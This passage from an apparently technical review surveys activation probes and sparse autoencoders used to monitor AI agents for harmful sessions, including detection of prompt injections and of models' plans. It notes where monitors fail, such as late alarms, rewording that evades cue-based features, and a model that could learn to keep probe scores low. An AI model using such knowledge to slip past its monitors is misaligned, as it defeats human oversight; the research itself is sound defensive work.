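Fixed-query attention, which Google's ordinary attention probe uses for pooling, also draws on the whole session, but it did worse on chunks than using no memory. Once the probe has read a token, that token's weight relative to other tokens never changes, and new tokens count for less as the text grows, as they did in long Gemini prompts. The score may therefore rise slowly when the user turns to something harmful and stay high after the session returns to harmless work.

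The errors fit this explanation. At the 5% setting, fixed-query attention caught more harmful chunks than the stateless probe, but it also flagged 16.7% of the harmless ones, nearly twice as many as the probe did.

OpenAI's design, which Makelov and colleagues published in November 2026, adds decay to this kind of attention, according to Alfano and colleagues. In the simplest form of decay, the running total of the weights becomes

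Z_t = λ·Z_{t−1} + exp(s_t)

where s_t is the new token's attention score and λ is slightly below 1. Without decay, if all tokens have equal scores, the last token in a 19,000-token session has about 0.005% of the weight. With λ at 0.999, it has about 0.1%, however long the session is. But this rule fades every old token at the same rate, whether or not it matters, while a recurrent probe's gate can hold on to one fact and discard another. Alfano and colleagues tested fixed-query attention only without decay, so their poor result for it doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's system.

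Full attention avoids this problem because it computes new weights at every token, so it can shift to whichever earlier text matters now. It scored 0.871 on chunks, close to the recurrent probe. But its compute grows with the square of the session's length. By the researchers' formulas, full attention needs about 15 times as much arithmetic as the recurrent probe on a session of 19,000 tokens and more than 160 times as much on one of 221,000.

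### Labels matter more than memory

Alfano and colleagues also trained pairs of recurrent probes that differed only in their labels. They trained one probe in each pair on a label for every chunk, and the other on a single label for the whole trace. The table shows the partial AUROC for the pair trained at the lowest of three learning rates.

| Training labels | Harmful requests | Harmful help from the agent | Whole traces |
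|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per trace | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

Training on trace labels instead of chunk labels made the probe slightly better at recognising harmful traces but much worse at finding the harmful part. The other two learning rates gave the same pattern. The score for locating requests fell by about 0.26, more than five times the gap between the recurrent and stateless probes. A stateless probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.863 on requests, far better than a recurrent probe trained on trace labels.

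The softmax-weighted loss explains why, since a few high scores are enough to make it small. With one label per trace, training does little to raise the probe's scores on the other harmful chunks or lower its scores on the surrounding harmless ones. Kulkarni's results with conversation labels also suggested this.

### Training a probe to follow one reply

Detailed labels are expensive, but a different training rule can partly replace them. In *Kelp*, a study from Alibaba, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a recurrent probe with about 20 million parameters that monitors a model's reply as the model writes it. The probe compresses the prompt into a starting state, then uses two gates to update that state at every token of the reply. One gate works like the gate in minGRU, and the other controls how much of the old state enters the new candidate state. Unlike minGRU's gate, both depend on the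 old state as well as the current token.

The training data labelled only whole replies, so Li and colleagues added an assumption about where harm occurs. Their loss is

L = L_ends + λ₁·mean|z_t − z_{t−1}| + λ₂·mean[max(0, z_{t−1} − z_t)]

where z_t is the harm score at token *t*. L_ends pushes the first ten tokens towards "harmless" and the last ten towards the reply's label. The second term penalises any change in the score between neighbouring tokens, and the third adds a further penalty for decreases. Together they encourage the score to start low and, in a harmful reply, rise once and stay high.

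They tested the memory and the training rule separately on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives F1 scores on two datasets. "End of reply" uses the probe's score at the last token, while "any token" flags a reply as soon as one token's score crosses the threshold.

| Probe | WildGuard, end of reply | WildGuard, any token | S-Eval, end of reply | S-Eval, any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
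| Neither | 0.241 | 0.498 | 0.702 | 0.784 |
| Memory only | 0.843 | 0.509 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| Training rule only | 0.667 | 0.412 | 0.885 | 0.853 |
| Both | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.925 |

On WildGuard, memory alone greatly improved the verdict at the end of the reply but hardly changed the any-token result, which is the one that matters for stopping a reply partway through. The training rule alone made the any-token result worse, and only the combination clearly improved it. Li and colleagues credit the training rule with the largest gains in the any-token test, but on S-Eval memory alone helped more than the training rule alone. The combination did best on both datasets.

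The assumption behind the rule fits a single reply better than a long session. If the system stops a harmful reply at the first alarm, the score does not need to fall again. In a session, however, an agent may refuse a harmful request and then return to ordinary work with the user. Alfano and colleagues want the score to fall in that case, and chunk labels let a probe learn to lower it. Li and colleagues also used replies much shorter than an agent's session, with training texts capped at 4,096 tokens.

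### When the alarm comes

A monitor can classify a trace correctly but raise the alarm too late. Alfano and colleagues compared the recurrent probe's first alarm at the 5% setting with the first harmful chunk in each of the 2,828 harmful traces.

| First alarm | Traces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 9.9% |
| Within it | 1,586 | 56.1% |
| After it | 795 | 28.1% |
| Never | 168 | 5.9% |

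The probe flagged 94% of these traces at some point, but only 66% by the end of the first harmful chunk. When the alarm came later, the system could still have prevented the harm if the first harmful chunk was a request and the agent was still planning, but not if the agent had already run a destructive command. The published counts don't separate these cases.

Early alarms are also ambiguous. Some may be false alarms in harmful traces, while others may reflect signs of harm that the labelling model missed. The recurrent probe flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks in harmful traces, but only 0.8% of the chunks in traces that were harmless throughout. The researchers read some of the flagged chunks from harmful traces, and many seemed harmful despite their labels. The probe's memory could also explain part of the difference, since a chunk that looks harmful may raise the score of the next one.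 Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes.

To act on an alarm, the monitor also has to run while the model is working. Servers process tokens from many users in one batch, and *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that matches each activation to its request. A stateful probe must receive each session's tokens in order, and the server must keep each session's state separate. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, the model writes at least one more token after the probe signals a stop, because the program has already scheduled the next step.

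Reflection AI's version withholds each token until its score arrives. With 64 users at once, this reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when the probe shared a processor with the model and by 0.6% when the probe had its own processor. In October 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire described a similar arrangement for cyber monitors on Kimi K3, but it did not release the software openly, according to Alfano and colleagues.

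### Longer sessions

All the monitors identified harmful chunks less accurately as the preceding text grew longer, though the recurrent probe remained the most accurate. The recurrent probe's memory can't be the only cause of the decline, because the stateless probe and the language models reading text also got worse. Attention in both the monitored model and the text monitors may become diluted over long inputs. But the content of the sessions also changed with length, and only 29 traces had more than 128,000 tokens before a chunk, so the cause is uncertain.

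The test set also contains few traces that take a long time to become harmful. In the synthetic and supplier data, only 91 of 1,369 harmful traces had their first harmful chunk after the first 8,000 tokens. The results are therefore better evidence about locating harmful steps in sessions that became harmful early than about recognising a plan that builds up slowly over tens of thousands of tokens.

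The probes raised few false alarms on long harmless sessions. Alfano and colleagues ran them on 3,217 real coding sessions, some with more than a million tokens, without changing the thresholds. At the 5% setting, the recurrent probe flagged 0.56% of the sessions, the stateless probe 0.65% and fixed-query attention 1.62%. These rates are far below 5% because the validation traces used to set the thresholds were deliberately difficult. The overall difference between the recurrent and stateless probes is within the margin of error, although the recurrent probe flagged fewer sessions longer than 128,000 tokens.

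### How far to trust the comparison

A language model produced the labels for both training and testing, so a high score means that a probe agrees with that model's judgements. If the labelling model regularly misses some kind of attack, the probe can learn to miss it too, and the test won't show this. The labels also favour the probes over the text monitors. The probes were trained on a million judgements from the same procedure that produced the test labels, while Kimi K3 received written instructions and judged each chunk once. On the isolated requests, whose labels came from elsewhere, Kimi K3 had a partial AUROC of 0.877, slightly above the recurrent probe's 0.867.

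This problem has less effect on the comparison between the recurrent and stateless probes, because both learned from the same labels. But the labelling model judged each chunk with the earlier conversation in view, so the labels include context-dependent harm only where that model recognised it. The error estimates also leave out differences between training runs, which mattered for some of the Gemini probes.

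At the 1% setting, the recurrent probe caught 92.1% of harmful traces in the synthetic collection but only 72.7% in the deployment data. When trained on synthetic traces alone, it had a partial AUROC of 0.698 on chunks from deployment and supplier data. Adding data from those sources to the training set raised this to 0.836.

Attacks that had succeeded against Beam gave more encouraging results. An automated attacker had succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts (8.27%). When Alfano and colleagues replayed these successes at the 5% setting, the probe flagged 1,171 before Beam began its answer and another 24 during the answer. The unflagged successes made up 0.56% of all attempts and covered 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. However, the attacker had never faced the probe, so it had no chance to adapt.

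In all of these tests, the user was the one trying to cause harm. Alfano and colleagues did not test a model that deliberately tries to evade monitoring. They consider this gap especially important if developers use probe scores in training, since the model could then learn to keep the scores low without becoming safer.

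## Features learned from spans of text

The probes described so far learned from examples that people or language models had labelled, so each detects the kind of harm in its labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to. If one feature responded to a cover story that builds up over a page, a monitor could use it without any labelled cover stories. Standard SAEs learn few features like that, and since late 2025 researchers have proposed four designs intended to learn more.

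### One code for each token

A typical SAE has two steps:

f_t = TopK(ReLU(W_e·h_t + b_e))

ĥ_t = W_d·f_t + b_d

Here h_t is the activation at token *t*, f_t is the list of feature values, and ĥ_t is the reconstruction. ReLU turns negative values into 0, and TopK keeps only the largest of the remaining values. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the squared error ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖², averaged over tokens. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries of about 16,000 features, with about 20 active per token on average.

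Both steps use one activation at a time, so shuffling the training activations would leave the total error unchanged. Training therefore rewards a feature for helping to reconstruct the current token's activation, not for staying active through a passage. Much of that activation concerns the word itself and what may follow it. For example, one published SAE has features for "The" at the start of a sentence and for the full stop at the end.

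SAEs represent broader concepts less well, because they may split one concept among several features or absorb part of it into a narrower feature. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) reports that the features that do represent concepts often fire at scattered positions instead of steadily.

A concept can also be missing from an SAE's output entirely. Suppose a passage of 100 tokens is about plant biology, and a feature for that topic would have a value of 0.5 at every token. If each token also has 20 features of its own with values above 1, an SAE that keeps only the 20 largest values per token will drop the topic feature at every token.

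### Features that agree with their neighbours

Bhalla and colleagues assume that the subject of a text changes slowly from word to word, while grammar changes quickly. Their Temporal SAE reserves a fifth of the dictionary for high-level features. Those features must reconstruct each activation as well as they can by themselves, and the whole dictionary must then reconstruct it more exactly. A further loss term compares neighbouring tokens:

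L = −log [exp(cos(z_t, z_{t−1})) / Σ_j exp(cos(z_t, z_{t−1}^{(j)}))]

Here z_t contains the high-level feature values at token *t*, cos is the cosine similarity, and *j* runs over all the texts in the training batch. A mirror-image term does the same in the other direction. The loss is low when the high-level features resemble those one token earlier and differ from those in other texts. Without the other texts in the denominator, features that never changed would also give a low loss.

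On Gemma2-2b, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance in the activations, about the same as two standard designs (75% and 76%). Probes trained on its features were better than probes trained on the standard designs' features at identifying the subject of an exam question and at telling which question a token came from.

Bhalla and colleagues tested changes to the loss on a smaller model. When they replaced the contrastive term with a plain penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens, accuracy fell by 7 points for the subject and 10 for the question. When they kept the contrastive term but compared each token with a random earlier one, accuracy rose by 11 points for the question and fell by 10 for the part of speech. Because the number of active features is fixed, information about the passage partly displaces information about the word.

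The trained SAE encoder still computes each token's features from that token's activation alone. But when the researchers joined unrelated texts, some features kept firing after the subject had changed, so the language model's activations must still have contained information about the old subject. A monitor built on such features might keep raising alarms after a session had returned to harmless work.

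In their safety case study, Bhalla and colleagues examined pairs of replies in which human raters had chosen the less harmful one. They averaged each feature over each reply and compared the chosen replies with the rejected ones. Features such as "crime and malicious activities" were stronger in the rejected replies, as expected, but so were features for formal language and quotations. Raters had often preferred a short, irrelevant reply to a detailed harmful one, so the rejected replies were longer. A probe trained on these labels could therefore learn length instead of harm. Bhalla and colleagues did not test the design as a harm detector, so their results don't show how many harmful replies the features would catch.

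### A timescale for each feature

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, object that the Temporal SAE fixes in advance which features should be slow. They first checked whether ordinary SAE features persist at all. For a feature with direction d, let p_t = d·h_t be the strength of that direction at token *t*. The measure is

R(τ) = (E[p_{t+τ} | active at t] − E[p]) / (E[p_t | active at t] − E[p])

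R is 1 if the direction is still at full strength τ tokens after the feature fired, and 0 if it has returned to its average. R fell more slowly in natural documents than in control texts made of sentences from different documents, and the rate varied widely between features. The activation therefore contains some of the signal after the feature has stopped firing.

Their design gives each feature a running state:

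m_t = λ·m_{t−1} + (1 − λ)·a_t

Here a_t is the feature's ordinary value at token *t*, and λ is learned separately for each feature during training. The SAE reconstructs the activation from the states instead of the ordinary values. Each state is a moving average, as in the Anthropic and Google probes, but every feature has its own rate. At λ = 0.9, a value's contribution falls by half after about 7 tokens. At 0.999, the highest value the design allows, this takes about 690 tokens. λ stays fixed after training, unlike a recurrent probe's gate.

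Most features were fast, and a small fraction were slow. The slowest 1% changed far more smoothly than the Temporal SAE's high-level features, and a probe using the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as one using features chosen with subject labels. Reconstruction was close to that of standard SAEs. The slow features were harder to interpret than the fast ones. On Gemma-2-2B, descriptions written by a language model predicted the slow features' activity with a score of 0.79, compared with 0.89 for the fast features.

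New activity in the slow features also appeared more often at punctuation and conjunctions, while new activity in the fast features appeared more often at nouns. A passage-level signal at a comma may look like noise to someone reading the highlighted tokens. The ADTGuard score that first crossed its threshold at a Markdown delimiter may have done so for a similar reason.

This is the only one of the four designs whose developers report testing it on attack detection. Luo and colleagues used sessions in which an agent had read documents or tool results, some of which contained a prompt injection. They included only injections that had failed, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting a harmful action. They then ran Gemma-2-2B on each session as an outside monitor. They trained a linear probe at the last token of the untrusted text and applied it, without retraining, at positions up to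 350 tokens later.

The fast features and the standard SAEs gave the strongest signals at the end of the untrusted text. At later tokens, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow features kept a clearer signal. In a second experiment, the researchers asked Gemma whether an injection had occurred and steered its activations along directions built from each kind of feature. Directions from the slow features had the largest and most consistent effect on the answer.

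The first result follows partly from the design. A state with λ = 0.999 keeps 70% of its value after 350 tokens, so a probe trained at one position receives much the same input later in the text. The probes on ordinary activations had to work at positions they were not trained on, which also caused problems for the last-token probes that Doda ran across whole prompts. A monitor that recorded its highest score would also have kept the early detection without slow features.

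Persistence would matter more if the monitor had to connect the injection with something the agent did hundreds of tokens later. Each feature's state reflects only that feature's past, but a linear probe could combine the states of two features, as the recurrent cyber probe can combine separate numbers in its state. The test couldn't show this because Luo and colleagues left out the sessions in which the agent obeyed the injection.

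### Averaging a whole turn

Der and colleagues, working at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, change only the input. They average the activations over one turn, meaning one message from the user or the model, and train an ordinary SAE to reconstruct the average:

h̄ = (1/n)·Σ_t h_t

In the plant-biology example, the topic still averages 0.5, while a feature that reaches 3 at one token averages 0.03, so the topic now ranks near the top.

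An event that has a value of 6 at two tokens and 0 elsewhere averages only 0.12 over a 100-token turn. A turn has many broad properties, such as its language, format and tone, and if enough of them average above 0.12, the event drops out of the code. An event can also drop out without this competition. Suppose a feature would have a value of +10 at ten tokens and −1 at the other 390 before the ReLU step. The average is (100 − 390)/400, or about −0.7, which ReLU sets to 0. An SAE that encoded each token first and then added up the results would get 100.

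Averaging also discards the order of the activations. Some information about word order survives because the model used word order to compute the activations, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have different averages. But the average can't show whether a user mentioned a target before or after asking for an exploit, unless the model represented that fact somewhere in the turn.

Nor can averaging connect two pieces that the model has left separate, for the same reason that adding up token scores can't.

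Der and colleagues trained their SAEs, with 32,768 features and 128 active at a time, on activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the reconstruction error as a share of the activations' squared size, so an SAE that always returned zeros would score 1.

| Design | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
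| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Two separate SAEs | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The turn-averaged SAE does worse on single tokens than returning zeros. The nested design avoids most of this loss. Half of its features must reconstruct the turn average, and all of them together must reconstruct each token. The last row uses one SAE for the average and another for what remains of each token after subtracting the average.

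In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged features included one for "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the per-token features covered digits and numerical reasoning but not the mistake. To get per-token features for the whole turn, Der and colleagues summed each feature over the turn and kept the 128 features with the largest sums. Using each feature's maximum instead captured the turn's general character far less reliably. The researchers picked the examples by hand to illustrate the contrast, but they also report that a language model judged the turn-averaged descriptions more complete overall.

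A fixed number of features per turn makes long conversations much easier to study. A ten-turn conversation of 5,000 tokens produces about 1,280 active features per layer in this design, compared with 640,000 in a per-token one. Der and colleagues use this smaller set of features to draw compact attribution graphs, the type of diagram Anthropic used to study the hidden word "bomb". They list better descriptions of turns, the nested design and the smaller graphs as their contributions, but not a harm detector.

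### Predicting the passage next door

An average still contains traces of particular words and formatting, and an SAE that has to reconstruct the average will spend features on them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, compared this with a different task. They took neighbouring chunks of 32 to 512 tokens from the same document, ran the language model on each separately, and averaged the activations in each. A Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs its own chunk's average. A Cross-Chunk SAE reads one chunk's average and predicts the other's:

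L = ½·(‖g(h̄_A) − h̄_B‖² + ‖g(h̄_B) − h̄_A‖²)

Here g is the whole SAE, and h̄_A and h̄_B are the two averages. Two passages about a volcano may share almost no words, so the subject is more useful than the wording for predicting the neighbour. A third version, Joint-Chunk, combines the two tasks.

The researchers trained all of these, along with a standard SAE and a Temporal SAE, on the same billion tokens, using activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The table gives some of the results.

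| Test | Token-level SAE | Chunk-level SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly sampled features that represent a high-level concept | 17.2% (standard) | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) |
| Neighbouring chunk found among the top five candidates, with few shared words | 64.1% (Temporal) | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) |
| Backtracking detected after removal of the usual cue words | under 5% (both) | 66% (Mean-Chunk) |

Backtracking means giving up one line of reasoning and trying another. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" shows backtracking without a cue word, while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the cue word "wait" but no backtracking. For each kind of reasoning, Wang and colleagues chose one feature from each dictionary and fixed its threshold before the test. On the original passages, which still had their cue words, the Temporal SAE had the highest recall for reasoning overall. So token-level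 features detected reasoning well when it was written in the usual way, but they were poor at detecting backtracking in unfamiliar wording, which someone trying to evade a monitor would use.

Testing a single feature at a time is demanding, and a probe that combined many token-level features might have done better. The 17.2% may also understate what a standard SAE learns, because the count included every sampled feature, and rarely used ones are less likely to pass. In the retrieval test, the researchers encoded each token and then averaged the codes for the token-level SAEs, but for the chunk-level SAEs they averaged the activations before encoding them.

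These designs have drawbacks for monitoring that the tests don't measure. An average isn't complete until the chunk ends, and an agent can run a destructive command in far fewer than 512 tokens. The chunks have a fixed length, unlike the labelled chunks in the study of hacking sessions, so a boundary may fall in the middle of a request. The model also processed each chunk separately, so attention couldn't bring in information from earlier in the document, as it did for the stateless cyber probe. Cross-Chunk gives little weight to one-off events, since they rarely help to predict the next passage. The practical tests covered retrieval, reasoning, the classification of scientific papers, and steering (changing a model's output by adding a feature's direction to its activations), but not the detection of harm.

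### Doesn't one token already contain the passage?

One objection to all four designs is that attention already solves the problem they address. Each activation reflects the text before it, so an ordinary per-token feature can represent a whole passage, and some do. One such feature in Der and colleagues' examples responded to neuroscience vocabulary across entire replies, and about a sixth of the standard features that Wang and colleagues sampled represented high-level concepts.

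Two of the comparisons support the objection with respect to the input. The Temporal SAE takes the same input as a standard SAE, one activation at a time, yet its features carry more information about the passage. Der and colleagues also ran their nested SAE on single tokens, and it still produced a feature for incorrect answers in the "95" example. In both cases, the model had already combined the information in individual activations, but the standard training objective had not produced features that made it readable.

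Ordinary features may still not be good enough. Luo and colleagues added feature values from earlier tokens to a standard SAE's reconstruction of the current one. This reduced the error when the values came from the same document but not when they came from other documents, so the code for a single token had left out some of the context in the activation. The backtracking test suggests that these gaps can matter in practice.

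These results concern dictionaries, but a supervised probe can learn any direction in the activation, including one for which an SAE has no feature. Even if standard SAEs miss a passage-level concept, a per-token probe might still detect it. To show that span-level features improve monitoring, researchers would have to compare them with good probes at the same false-positive rate, on harm spread over many tokens. None of the four papers reports such a comparison.

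### Token-level features as safety monitors

The most detailed test of SAE features as monitors is *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), which used a standard SAE with about 512,000 features and activations from a version of GPT-4o. Working at OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing tried to detect harassment and violence in expert-labelled passages, false answers to factual questions, and positive or negative opinions in film reviews.

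The SAE probe takes each feature's highest value in the passage, keeps the 1,000 features that differ most between the two classes in training, and fits a linear classifier to them. The plain probe uses the raw activation at the last token. Given enough training data, the SAE probe generally did better. With all the training data, ten features were enough for competitive results on harassment.

Much of the gain came from pooling the SAE features across tokens. When Tillman and Mossing read the features only at the last token, the moderation results got substantially worse. On film reviews, reading only the last token worked better than pooling, probably because that token's features already reflected the overall opinion and the other tokens mainly added noise.

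Taking the maximum of each number in the raw activations across tokens made the plain probe worse. A single number in an activation usually has no clear meaning, so neither does its maximum, but a feature's maximum shows how strongly one concept appeared. The SAE probe can combine different kinds of evidence from different tokens by itself, as can MultiMax and the probe that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on reasoning.

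The SAE probe was less reliable on unfamiliar text. After training on English, it did worse in other languages than a last-token probe that was equally accurate in English. Tillman and Mossing got better results on new kinds of text, with fewer labels, by adding a question about the passage and probing the activation at the end, much as Anthropic's suffix probe does. Combining the two methods added little. Tillman and Mossing also observed informally that a much smaller language model fine-tuned for moderation did as well as their best probes or slightly better.

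Earlier studies had reached mixed conclusions, with SAEs rarely beating the best alternative. The OpenAI result is weaker evidence for SAEs than it seems, because its plain probe used only the last token. In later studies of high-stakes conversations and reasoning models, last-token probes did much worse than probes that pooled across tokens. A simple average would not have closed the gap, since Tillman and Mossing found that averaging the raw activations did worse than using the last token. But they didn't try a recurrent probe or one with learned attention. Their comparison shows that SAE features with maximum pooling can beat a last-token probe, but not whether they would beat the stronger probes of 2026.

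In the later injection experiment, standard SAE features gave a stronger signal than the raw activation at the end of the untrusted text. Every probe read the same token there, so pooling can't explain the advantage.

### Single neurons as detectors

Training an SAE on a large model takes a lot of compute. OpenAI trained one on more than 140 billion tokens. A model's own neurons need no extra training, but researchers had largely given up on interpreting them, partly because a neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires. In at most about 1% of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

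One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why this helps with interpretation more than with detection. It adds the name "John" in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is easy to understand, but a monitor that treated its activity as a sign of hacking would also flag text about the Gospel's author.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them most and on what they added to the output, without training a classifier on labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

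Neurons are therefore most attractive for new kinds of misuse that have no labelled examples yet. For harm spread over a passage, they have the same limits as other per-token features, including the need for a pooling rule.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, including monitors that read internal activations. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

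## Plans and intentions before the act

A model that can reason without writing its steps down may also settle on an action before its text shows it. The harm would then lie in tokens the model hasn't written yet. A probe could give warning only if the model represents its coming action and the probe can tell this apart from everything else the model represents about its situation.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

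The clearest evidence that a model can represent later text in advance comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which also studied the hidden word "bomb", Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The attribution graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features, which later helped make "rabbit" the final word and also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers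 suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead.

To locate the plan, the researchers suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green" at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. They then injected "green" and "rabbit" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

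A plan for a whole line was therefore present at a single token, the line break. A probe scoring every token could have detected it there, provided that the pooling rule kept a single high score. A last-token probe could have detected it too, because the line break was the last token of the prompt. But an agent can form a plan at any point in a session, so the designer of its monitor wouldn't know in advance which token to read.

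The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or their dictionary may lack features for some words. The 70% figure measures how often the model follows an artificial plan, not how often it makes its own. Features for two candidate words were also active at the line break, so the model had not yet chosen between them. A monitor that reads these features could flag a harmful option that the model considered and then dropped.

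Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote it to mention a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and steered Opus along the difference. With enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the method worked only about half the time. One possible reason is that the plan is spread over several tokens, which would also make it harder for a per-token probe to detect.

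### Where other models keep the rhyme

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average activation for lines ending in one sound, subtracted the average for lines ending in another, and added the difference to the activation at one token. Steering Gemma2 9B from "-ing" to "-ight" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

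Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The effect at the last word doesn't show that a model planned the rhyme in advance, because changing the activation there is much like changing the word itself. A model that looks back at this word only when it produces the rhyme would also respond to the change.

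Maar and colleagues found separate evidence that the models prepare for the rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to fill in that word. It still chose a word with the right rhyme sound more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have set up the rhyme. This doesn't show where the model stored the goal while it wrote.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compares what a probe can read at the line break with what the model uses. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens later on average. In the largest model of each of three families, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. Ma and Rui then used activation patching, replacing the activations at one token with those from a poem that had a different rhyme. The table gives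 the share of lines that switched to the other poem's rhyme when they patched every layer at that token.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Each figure comes from 100 lines but only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the models is still very large. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme starts to depend on the line break instead of the last word at around layer 30, and five attention heads move most of the rhyme information there. In the other models, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break, but that position had almost no effect on what the model wrote. Attention had probably copied information about the last word to the line break, where later tokens made little use of it.

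An unused copy of the plan can still give a correct warning, as long as it still matches the information the model does use. But removing that copy wouldn't stop the model from carrying out the plan.

In two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the decisive position came much later. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the token-by-token test on both. In one example, injecting the word "around" at the last token raised that word's probability to 46%, while injecting it at any earlier token left the probability at about 5 in 100 million. The prompt already included the final line up to its last word, so a monitor would have had one token's notice. In a July 2026 revision, Jacopin adds that intervening at the line break has no effect in these models.

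### Prediction without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that researchers use the word "planning" too loosely. They propose that a model plans for a word if its internal representation of that word (1) causes the model to write the word later and (2) causes it to write earlier text that prepares for the word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas". This meets the first condition if the representation later causes the model to write "Austin", but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" even if it had not represented "Austin".

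Qwen-3 14B met both conditions in short sentences. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it activated features for "accountant", which made "an" more likely than "a". Switching off such features made the model worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five helped where a model had chosen wrongly. In couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead, which fits the low figure for Qwen in the table.

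The features for "accountant" seemed to represent the word in general rather than specifically an intention to write it. The "green" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku also responded to the word in many contexts. A probe that reads only such a feature can't distinguish a model that is about to write the word from one that has just read it. A monitor that relied on a similar feature for "exploit" could therefore confuse an attack with a security report.

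Several other studies only predict what a model will do. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trained probes to predict properties of a reply, such as a character's choice in a story. The probes were accurate near the start of the reply, got worse in the middle and recovered towards the end. Hanna and Ameisen object that a model's output can be predictable without a plan, as when it writes the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6.

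The same objection applies to longer tasks. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, used probes to predict the results of an agent's edits better than chance up to about 25 steps before it made them. *Goal-Drift Probes* predicted an agent's failures three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. Both could provide useful warnings, but neither requires the agent to have decided anything. Edits are likely to go wrong when the task is hard, and an agent that has lost track of its goal can fail without planning to.

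### A tempting situation or a decision

The difference matters most for harmful acts, because harm is more likely in some situations than in others. Suppose a model misbehaves in 60% of runs in a tempting situation and in 5% of runs in an ordinary one. A probe that recognises only the situation scores every run in the tempting situation higher than every run in the ordinary one. With 1,000 runs of each kind, its AUROC is about 0.81, and its accuracy is 10 percentage points better than always guessing "harmless". But within either situation, it does no better than chance at identifying the runs that end in harm.

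*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, ICML 2026) tested three methods that might have warned of harmful behaviour. Each produced a signal that was convincing by some measure but failed a check on what the signal meant.

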